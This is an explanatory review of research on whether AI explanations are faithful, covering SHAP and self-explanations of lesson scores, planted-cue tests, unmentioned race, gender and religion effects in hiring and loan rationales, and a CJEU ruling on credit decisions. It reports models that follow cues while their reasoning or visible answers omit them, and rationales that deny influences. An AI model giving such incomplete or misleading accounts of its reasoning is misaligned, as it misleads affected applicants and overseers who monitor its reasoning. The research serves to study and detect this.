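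The table shows the six models that the researchers examined most closely. The first three use SHAP's lists and the last three their own.

| Model | Fall after 1 deletion | After 9 | After 10 | After 10 random deletions | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.080 | 0.315 | 0.329 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | 0.051 | 0.210 | 0.219 | 0.075 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.049 | −0.064 | 0.16 |
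| Qwen3 235B | 0.031 | 0.247 | 0.388 | −0.036 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.017 | 0.131 | 0.174 | −0.076 | 1.60 |
| Mistral Small | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.77 |

If a larger fall means a more faithful list, a language model produced the best list. Subtracting the effect of random sentences of similar length widens the gap between Qwen3 235B (0.42) and BERT large (0.25), and makes Llama 3.1 8B equal to BERT large.

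The order of the sentences is better evidence for SHAP. With BERT large, the first deletion lowers the score most and each later one lowers it less, as expected if the ranking is right. With Qwen3 235B, more than a third of the total drop comes from the tenth deletion, which should matter least, and after nine deletions the score has fallen less than with BERT large. Qwen3 235B often listed fewer than ten sentences, so the last average may cover a different set of segments. For five of the nine language models, deleting the sentence they ranked first slightly raised the average score.

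SHAP also looks better if each fall is measured in standard deviations of the model's scores. BERT large's fall is 0.80 of a standard deviation, while Qwen3 235B's is 0.34. BERT large's scores are rarely far from 4.1, so a fall of a third of a point is a big change. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether falls are measured in points or in standard deviations, and the study gives no strong reason to prefer either.

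Language models are at a further disadvantage because they give whole-number marks. The test detects the effect of a sentence that lowers BERT large's mark from 4.14 to 4.09, but a sentence with a similar influence on a language model may leave its mark at 4. The researchers could have reduced this problem by averaging the marks from 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the language model gives each one.

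Positive and negative changes can also cancel when averaged. Suppose one segment scores 6 and its list cites good questions, whose deletion lowers the score to 5. Another segment scores 2 and its list cites curt replies, whose deletion raises the score to 3. Both lists cite sentences that affected the score, but the average change is 0. This could particularly affect the results for a strict model like Qwen3 235B, making its lists look less faithful, because a faithful explanation of a low score cites sentences that lowered it. The same can happen to SHAP's lists if they include such sentences. Averaging the absolute changes would prevent cancelling, but would also count random fluctuations, so it would need the same comparison with random deletions.

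Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that deletion tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves at all, partly because two prompts that look nearly identical to a person can produce different predictions. Random deletions partly address this objection because they changed the average score much less than deleting Qwen3 235B's list did.

### Swapping the lists

These results don't separate the effect of the explanation method from the effect of the model. SHAP was used only on fine-tuned models, whose scores already have one term per sentence, and the language models' lists were used only to explain language models. The swap keeps the scoring model fixed and changes the list.

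| Scoring model | Fall with its own kind of list | Fall with three lists of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.329 | 0.019 to 0.022 |
| ALBERT base | 0.219 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | 0.049 | 0.003 to 0.007 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.388 | 1.280 to 1.435 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 | −0.567 to 0.133 |
| Mistral Small | 0.033 | −0.163 to 0.049 |

The top half shows that, for a fine-tuned model, SHAP's list is far better than a language model's. This is unsurprising, because SHAP runs the fine-tuned model many times with different sentences removed, while the language model sees only the transcript and a score. On BERT large and ALBERT base, the language models' lists did even worse than random sentences, though cancelling may partly explain this.

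In the bottom half, SHAP's lists had a much larger effect on Qwen3 235B than the model's own list did, which is the study's strongest result for SHAP. On the other two language models, one in three borrowed lists raised the score and the others had small effects. Bueno and colleagues say that SHAP explanations generalise across architectures, but that claim is too strong for these mixed results.

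Even the Qwen3 235B result needs to be replicated. The model's average score was 2.80, so a fall of 1.4 would leave the average segment close to the lowest possible mark. The researchers report that the first deletion often caused a large jump and later ones did little, which would mean that removing one sentence from a 15-minute segment sharply lowered the score. The fall is also about the same size as the gap between Qwen3 235B's average and the fine-tuned models' average of about 4.1. Mistakenly using a fine-tuned model's score as the starting score would therefore produce a similar fall. The results for the other two language models don't fit that explanation as well, so it is only a possibility to check.

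A more direct test would apply SHAP, or a sentence-deletion method that takes less computation, to Qwen3 235B itself and compare the result with the model's own list. This would take many runs per segment, but both explanations would be of the same model.

### What the two lists have in common

The two kinds of list share few sentences. Their mean Jaccard similarity, the number of shared sentences divided by the number of distinct sentences across both lists, is 0.085. Two lists of ten score 1/19, or 0.05, if they share one sentence and 2/18, or 0.11, if they share two. The mean slightly overstates the agreement, because two complete lists have to match in a segment with ten sentences or fewer. The 17 shortest segments could account for about 0.014 of the average.

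The language models' lists and SHAP's lists both consist mostly of teachers' sentences, but the language models' choices look more sensible. A random sample of them includes "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side", which is recognisably feedback, while SHAP's sample includes "635." and "1, 2, 3." A teacher would find the language models' list more convincing, but SHAP's is the more faithful explanation of a fine-tuned model's score. The small overlap between the lists doesn't prove that either is wrong, because they explain different models, which may rely on different sentences.

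Based on the study, a school that scores lessons with a fine-tuned model shouldn't ask a language model to explain the scores. When a language model lists evidence for its own score, the list can contain sentences that affect the score, but a teacher shouldn't assume that the first one matters most. It is still unknown whether SHAP would explain a language model's score better than the language model does.

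### A list of sentences is not a written rationale

Bueno and colleagues also call the language models' lists rationales, but the models wrote only sentence numbers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that the form of an explanation can matter a great deal. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to a second question on the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

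| Explanation of the first answer | Extra answers predicted exactly (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most important word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The important words and sentences came from altering the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Only the whole sentences did better than reasons written after the answer, and reasoning written before the answer did best. A rationale written before a teaching score might therefore do better than the lists Bueno and colleagues tested.

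This tests usefulness, though, and much of the benefit had little to do with the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers, and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. Most of the benefit probably came from information about the passage, such as the fact that it didn't contain the answer.

### Rationales compared with a human rater's

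Another way to judge a written rationale is to compare it with an expert's. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven language models score emails written in Chinese by 30 American college students on a scale from 0 to 6 and give reasons. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each model's rationale and a certified rater's.

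When the model and rater gave the same score, mean similarity ranged from 0.43 for GPT-4 to 0.60 for OpenAI's o1. In the paper's tables, six of the seven models had lower similarity when the scores matched than when they differed, although according to its discussion, similarity was consistently higher when they matched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rationales, for example, had a mean similarity of 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they differed by a point. Most of these averages come from 10 to 19 essays, and one comes from a single essay, so the differences may be due to chance.

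GPT-4o agreed best with the rater's scores (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the mean similarity between its rationales and hers was only 0.45. The o1 model's rationales were the most similar to hers, though its agreement on scores was 0.66.

The similarity figures are hard to interpret anyway. Before comparing the rationales, the researchers removed all Chinese characters, including any phrases quoted from the students' emails as evidence. They also removed common function words using a standard list that includes "not", so "not coherent" and "coherent" could end up the same. The rater who wrote the human rationales also prepared the models' training examples, some of which she had scored herself, and this may have made the models' rationales more like hers. A useful check would be to compare each model's rationale with her comments on a different email that got the same score. If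 the similarity hardly dropped, it would mostly reflect the rubric's vocabulary.

### Similar scores with different reasons

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) compares seven language models on the same 1,946 transcripts of company executives answering analysts' questions. The models scored each transcript on thirteen measures and briefly justified each score. They agreed most on sentiment, or how positive the executives sounded, with a mean rank correlation of 0.85, but the mean cosine similarity of their justifications for sentiment was only 0.69.

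A cosine of 0.69 has no fixed meaning, and an average transcript, at about 3,900 words, is long enough that two models could cite different examples of the same cheerful tone. The gap is still a reason not to assume that models which give the same score do so for the same reasons. They may have reached the score in different ways and described those ways faithfully, or reached it in the same way but described it differently.

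Models can also refer to the same evidence and score it differently. In one call, executives at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and scored political risk at 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion and gave 0. A list of cited passages would look much the same for both scores, and it would not show that the models differed on whether tariffs are a political risk. To explain the difference, a rationale has to include how the evidence affects the score as well as the evidence itself.

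When several language models praise a teacher for the same reason, they may share a bias, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts from the same collection of mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to the experts', probably because the models learned from similar text.

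### Why a teacher's reasons may not be the model's

Suppose a model gives higher marks when the teacher talks more. Teachers who ask a lot of follow-up questions also tend to talk more, so its marks partly agree with an expert's. When asked for its reasons, it gives the same one as the expert, that the teacher got pupils to explain their thinking. That may be true of the lesson, and the model can easily write it because the rubric is in the prompt and its training text contains many similar comments. But a teacher who responded by asking shorter and better questions could get a lower mark for talking less.

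The rationale is plausible because it resembles the expert's reasons, but this doesn't show that it is faithful, since a model that had actually scored the questioning would probably write the same thing. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term post-rationalisation for a similar problem with citations, where a source supports an answer but wasn't the basis for it. The teacher can still use the rationale as a comment on her lesson, because she can check it against the transcript, but she can't rely on it to contest the mark.

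Agreement between a rationale and the model's own scores is a better sign, but it can be weaker for detailed scores than for overall ones. *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) describes a model that scores language learners' speech. The model's rationales matched its scores well for whole sentences, but much less well for particular words and sounds. They were also often neutral in tone where human raters had been negative.

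Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria inside 25 language models that score English essays. They made versions of good essays that were worse on one criterion, such as grammar, and used the average difference in a model's internal activity between the good and bad versions as the direction for that criterion. If a model marks grammar separately, pushing its activity along the grammar direction should help an essay with bad grammar more than pushing it along the vocabulary direction. The advantage was only about 2% of the effect, and they couldn't detect it in any of the ten comparisons they could test. The same was true of the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters.

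If such a model wrote that it had marked an essay down for grammar, a teacher might well agree, even though the score came from something more like a general impression. But the models were fairly small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so larger models built for scoring may distinguish the criteria more clearly.

Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness improve together. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models explained their predictions by trying to edit the text so that the prediction would change. An explanation counted as faithful if the prediction did change. Larger models succeeded more often (the correlation between size and success was 0.87), and their edits overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked.

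## Do language models report what moved their judgement?

A rationale can be accurate but leave out what determined the score. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a cue to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and checking whether a model that follows the cue also mentions it.

### The planted-cue test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
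2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue points to.
4. Count how many rationales in those cases mention the cue.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and changes its answer on 30 of them when the prompt adds that a professor favours another option. If 12 of those 30 rationales mention the professor, the model's rate of reporting the cue is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, because the cue didn't change the answer.

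*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test. In one version, the prompt began with example questions whose right answers were all in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the next question too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and that their explanations never mentioned the pattern. It also gives the results of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that write long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

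Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a cue that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 downloadable reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. Across 10,276 cases in which a written cue changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

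These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the cue. A second method counted any match for words such as "professor" as an acknowledgement and passed the remaining cases to three other language models.

| Cue in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
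| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden tag contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor cue has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Reasoning that mentions the professor only in passing can count under the second method but not under Claude's. Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, and Young suggests that more explicit cues, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could all have contributed to the difference.

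People who receive a score usually see only the final answer, which mentions the cue much less often than the private reasoning does. In a keyword search, Young found the cue in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but 28.6% of the visible answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 55.4% of its 10,506 cases, the private reasoning mentioned the cue and the visible answer didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. Young describes the gap as suppression, but his prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply without reasons would have followed the instructions. A better test for scoring would ask for a visible rationale.

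Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted cues will become less useful as models stop following them, because too few cases will be left to count. Young's models still followed the written cues in about a third of runs.

### Labels on a pair of summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used cues to test five small language models as judges. Each judge read a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary, and explained why. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries with the same content in different words, so there was no good reason for a label to affect the verdict. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other by an older program, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless badges.

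In the clearest result, judges shown the wrong labels first and the correct ones afterwards changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases with an ordinary prompt. They had justified their first verdicts by the quality of the summaries, which hadn't changed.

Some of the other results are puzzling. With an ordinary prompt and correct labels, every shift in the verdicts was towards the summary that the labels favoured. With swapped labels, almost no shifts were towards the summary that the swapped labels favoured, although a judge that followed labels should have followed those too. The explanations also reportedly changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81. Under the printed formula, (1 − cosine)/2, that implies an average cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which would be very unusual for two explanations about the same summaries.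 The researchers may have used a different formula. They also report no confidence intervals.

They also had the judge collect its evidence first. It writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores each summary from the notes and ranks the two. With this procedure, judges changed their verdicts after seeing the correct labels in only 5% to 22% of cases. Part of the improvement may come from ties. Without labels, these judges called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs a tie, and a judge with no preference may be less likely to switch.

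Naming the four criteria without collecting evidence first didn't help. When the researchers padded one summary with repetition, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 9 to 14 percentage points with the criteria prompt, 4 to 11 with the ordinary prompt, and at most 2 with the evidence-first procedure. The printed version of the criteria prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the written reasons couldn't have guided the decision.

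### What hiring and loan rationales leave out

A CV already contains possible cues, such as the candidate's name. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real CVs to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked language models whether to interview the person. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, and the models hardly did so when the prompts were simple. But when the researchers added details about a real company, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

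A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no rationale that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision, and found no mention there either. Some of those reversals may have been chance, since a borderline candidate can be accepted on one run and rejected on the next. But chance should reverse decisions about equally often in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain the 10 to 11 percentage point gap in Claude's interview rates.

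Their other experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. In models whose internal activity they could edit, they located the directions that represent race and gender and moved the activity to a neutral midpoint. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, so these representations had probably influenced the decisions.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for unmentioned influences. A language model reads 30 applications, suggests factors that might affect decisions, and writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor. A factor counts as an unmentioned influence if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the rationales cite it in no more than 30% of the pairs that received different decisions. To test the method, the researchers told a model to secretly favour certain applicants. The method caught 85%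 of these secret preferences and flagged none of the preferences that the model stated openly.

The method was applied to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The loan approval rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B was 4.8 percentage points higher when the applicant seemed proficient in English, and 4.4 points higher when the application was in a formal tone. Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. The loan applications were synthetic, and some of these influences could be legitimate criteria that the model failed to mention.

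In one example, a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision from refusal to approval. The model cited the same debt-to-income ratio in both rationales. When it refused, it said the ratio was too high, and when it approved, it said the applicant's good credit outweighed the ratio. Neither rationale mentioned religion. An applicant would probably have found either one reasonable, and could have checked that the ratio was right.

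Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 points more often than those from a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions, but some of those decisions may have differed by chance rather than because of religion. The size and statistical significance of the effect imply roughly 350 such pairs, with about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 the majority. If the 130 were chance reversals, a similar number of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 that religion decided. If the roughly 43 pairs in which Claude cited religion were all among those 90, it reported religion's influence nearly half the time. Running each application twice without changing it would show how many decisions reverse by chance.

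A mention can also be misleading. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts this as a mention. If the detail did affect the decision, the denial would mislead the applicant more than silence would.

### Comparing self-explanations with SHAP

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) checked language models' explanations against SHAP values. They had four small models estimate the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker's licence would expire. In a separate prompt, they then named one feature at a time and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative.

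The researchers based the right answer for each feature on the correlation between its values and its SHAP values. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything in between as neutral. The models gave the right answer 25% to 57% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

The result is weaker evidence against self-explanation than it looks. The models were poor at the tasks, with an average AUC of 0.53 to 0.64 across the three, where 0.5 is chance. More importantly, the prompt was a question about a feature's impact on the task, and it included no cases and none of the model's own predictions. A model could correctly describe how debt affects real companies and still get the question wrong because debt affects its own predictions differently. The word "positive" is also ambiguous. More cash is good for a company but should lower the probability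 of bankruptcy, so the right answer depends on whether "positive" means good for the company or raising that probability.

A fairer test would give the model a case and its own prediction, and ask whether each feature had raised or lowered the probability.

### Reporting weights that researchers chose

Self-explanations did much better in an experiment that avoided most of these problems. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly chosen weights, then asked the models to state those weights.

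They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight from −100 to 100, and Macbeth prefers the flat with the higher weighted sum. Here is a version with two attributes, measured from 0 to 1, with weights of −60 for floor area and 40 for ceiling height:

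| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.5 | −54 + 20 = −34 |
| Flat B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −18 + 32 = 14 |

Macbeth chooses flat B. The training data contained 50 choices like this for each character, but never the weights.

After training, the models made new choices, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights were close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the estimated weights.

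| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the original models, without that training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After further training on reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The second row rules out common sense as the explanation. Macbeth's weights were random, so the original models couldn't guess them from common preferences, such as a liking for high ceilings. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

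The researchers further trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The models got better at reporting weights they had not been shown. They also improved on 100 new characters for whom they had learned no weights, where the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain part of those figures, since a model might use the same ordinary assumptions to choose a breakfast cereal and to describe its preferences.

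A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result for people describing their own choices is about 0.80. A trained model's report is therefore informative, but a points table based on it would have many wrong entries.

The experiment doesn't show that the models examine their own workings. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences, without any self-examination. This uncertainty matters less to someone who only needs the report to be accurate, but it makes the accuracy of reports about other kinds of decision harder to predict.

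These results are compatible with the hiring results. Plunkett and colleagues listed five attributes and asked about each one, while Karvonen and Marks checked whether the models mentioned, without being asked, influences they had been told to avoid. A model may be able to report an influence when asked and still leave it out of a rationale.

### Predicting the answer to a changed case

If a rationale is faithful, it should help someone predict what the model would do in a similar case. Mayne and colleagues tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a yes/no question about a record, such as whether an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share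 of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20 = 30%. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. No explanation could have achieved a 100% gain for every model, because some models answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36% and the maximum possible was 78%.

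Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The difference is evidence that models' explanations contain some information about themselves that other models' explanations lack. But about nine-tenths of the benefit was available from a model that had only the question and the answer. This may be because models often use similar reasons, so that one model's explanation can also be true of another, or because any sensible discussion of the record helps.

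Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it shouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it wouldn't.

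The positive result may not extend to less structured tasks. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested predictions by people, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studies mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, found no benefit from the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models' statements about what would change their behaviour were confident and specific, but often wrong. Stronger predictors could probably guess the behaviour fairly well already, so believing a false explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

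Training worked well for Plunkett and colleagues, who could give the models correct weights to learn from and a fixed list of attributes to report on. A developer who wants to train a scoring model to explain itself would first need reliable information about what moves its scores, and should test the model's explanations on new kinds of cases.

### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Researchers disagree about what this means for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes on the way to its answer. Barez and colleagues argue that this reasoning isn't enough to explain a model. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model.

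Under one definition, faithful reasoning must meet three requirements: the steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose all the relevant causes. One way to test the second requirement is to replace a step with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, that step wasn't a real reason for it.

Researchers have also found evidence without planting cues. Models sometimes make a mistake in one step and use the right figure later without correcting the mistake. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then add 13, the correct length, when working out the perimeter, so the written steps can't be how it got the answer. In another case, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate with other calculations, but described the method that children learn at school.

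Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a cue makes reasoning incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that happens in a large network, and the steps it does include may have affected the answer. They offer several kinds of evidence, mostly from small models.

First, they replaced reasoning that had failed the planted-cue test with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers, even though it didn't mention the cue.

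Second, they generated many responses to each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it almost 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model often has the information but leaves it out. However, the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of responses. If each response has a 10% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. An applicant normally gets one rationale, so her chance of seeing the cue mentioned would be only 10%.

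Their third and strongest argument separates two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. Suppose the cued answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and reasoning.

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the cued answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.10 | |
| With the cue | Original | 0.35 | 0.25 directly |
| Original | Written after seeing the cue | 0.40 | 0.30 through the reasoning |

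These numbers are invented, but Zaman and Srivastava did find that the professor cue influenced the decision through the reasoning in every small model they tested with it, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning was therefore not just a justification added after the decision was made.

The third row also shows why Barez and colleagues still have a point. The reasoning raised the probability of the cued answer because the cue had changed the reasoning. Someone who read it would see some of the steps that led to the answer, but not that the cue had influenced them. Reasoning can therefore help produce an answer and still mislead people about why the model gave it.

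Much of the disagreement is about whether reasoning must be complete to count as "faithful". Incomplete reasoning that affects the answer may be enough for a developer looking for a faulty step, but it isn't enough for a loan applicant if it leaves out what decided her case.

Others defend written reasoning on tasks that a model can't do without it, such as a long calculation that needs intermediate results. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on such tasks than in CV screening, where a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that reasoning can be necessary, but point out that it may still leave out something the model used. In their loan example, a model might have to write out the debt-to-income ratio to get it right. The decision also depended on whether the ratio was acceptable, and religion seems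 to have affected that judgement.

Scoring usually involves this kind of judgement, and models can often do it without writing anything first. Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a similar model without that training, and found the same number of unmentioned influences on loan decisions in both.

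### Reasons written before and after the score

Only reasons written before the score can affect it, but reasons written afterwards can still be accurate, as the reports of Macbeth's weights partly were. When they are accurate, the model has either reconstructed its reasons or happened to give the right ones.

Karvonen and Marks found that asking a model to reason before it answers can change its decision. When three leading models answered only yes or no, and the prompt described Meta's company culture, their interview rates differed by race by 6 to 9 percentage points. When they had to reason first, there was no measurable difference, although a difference reappeared when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. An employer therefore shouldn't get a quick decision from a model and then treat its later reasoning about the same CV as an explanation, because the second run makes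 a new decision, possibly for different reasons.

When a reasoning model shows its rationale before its score, it may still have reached the score first, in private reasoning that the applicant never sees. To know which came first, the employer has to keep the private reasoning as well.

Reasons written before the score are also easier to test. If a model writes that a candidate has managed staff for five years and then gives her a high score, the employer can change the sentence to say she has never managed anyone and have the model continue from there. If the score doesn't change, that reason probably had little effect. If the rationale was written after the score, the employer has to change the CV and score it again. Changing the CV is worth doing in both cases, including the name and other details the rationale doesn't mention, because editing the written reasons can't reveal the influence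 of anything they leave out.

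## Reasons a refused person can use: a court ruling and a test of written explanations

A refused person may want reasons either to challenge the decision or to change something and apply again. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what a company must tell someone who wants to challenge an automated decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether explanations written by language models would help someone who applies again, and found that a true reason often wouldn't.

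### A phone contract for €10 a month

The dispute in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, so CK asked for it.

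Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this didn't allow her to understand the score. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce that decision, considered that the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again, and in 2022 a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

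The information CK received showed that her credit was very good, but the assessment that the operator used to refuse her apparently found that she couldn't afford €10 a month. Richard de la Tour (2024), an adviser to the CJEU, reports in his opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that the Vienna court saw a "manifest contradiction" between the two. Equal weighting may accurately describe some calculation, but probably not the one that led to her refusal.

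CK could see that something was wrong only because the explanation pointed to the opposite result. If Dun & Bradstreet had described a false weighting that led to a low score, she could not have known it was false. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. For a scorecard, that would be the points table. The company would also disclose at least 25 comparable assessments of other people from about the same time, so that anyone could check whether the formula produced their actual scores.

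### What the Court requires

The CJEU ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The court didn't adopt the expert's list. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty by saying that its calculation is complicated.

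The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If the Vienna court confirms the mismatch, Dun & Bradstreet will have to explain how it reached the result the operator used, and why equal weighting gave a different one. The rest of the ruling is about whether people can understand the explanation, so a faithful printout of kernel values wouldn't be enough. A short points table might be acceptable, since the Court objected to complex formulas in particular.

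The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The judgment offers this only as a possibility, and the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also says it "could" be appropriate. The commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), however, presents it as a requirement.

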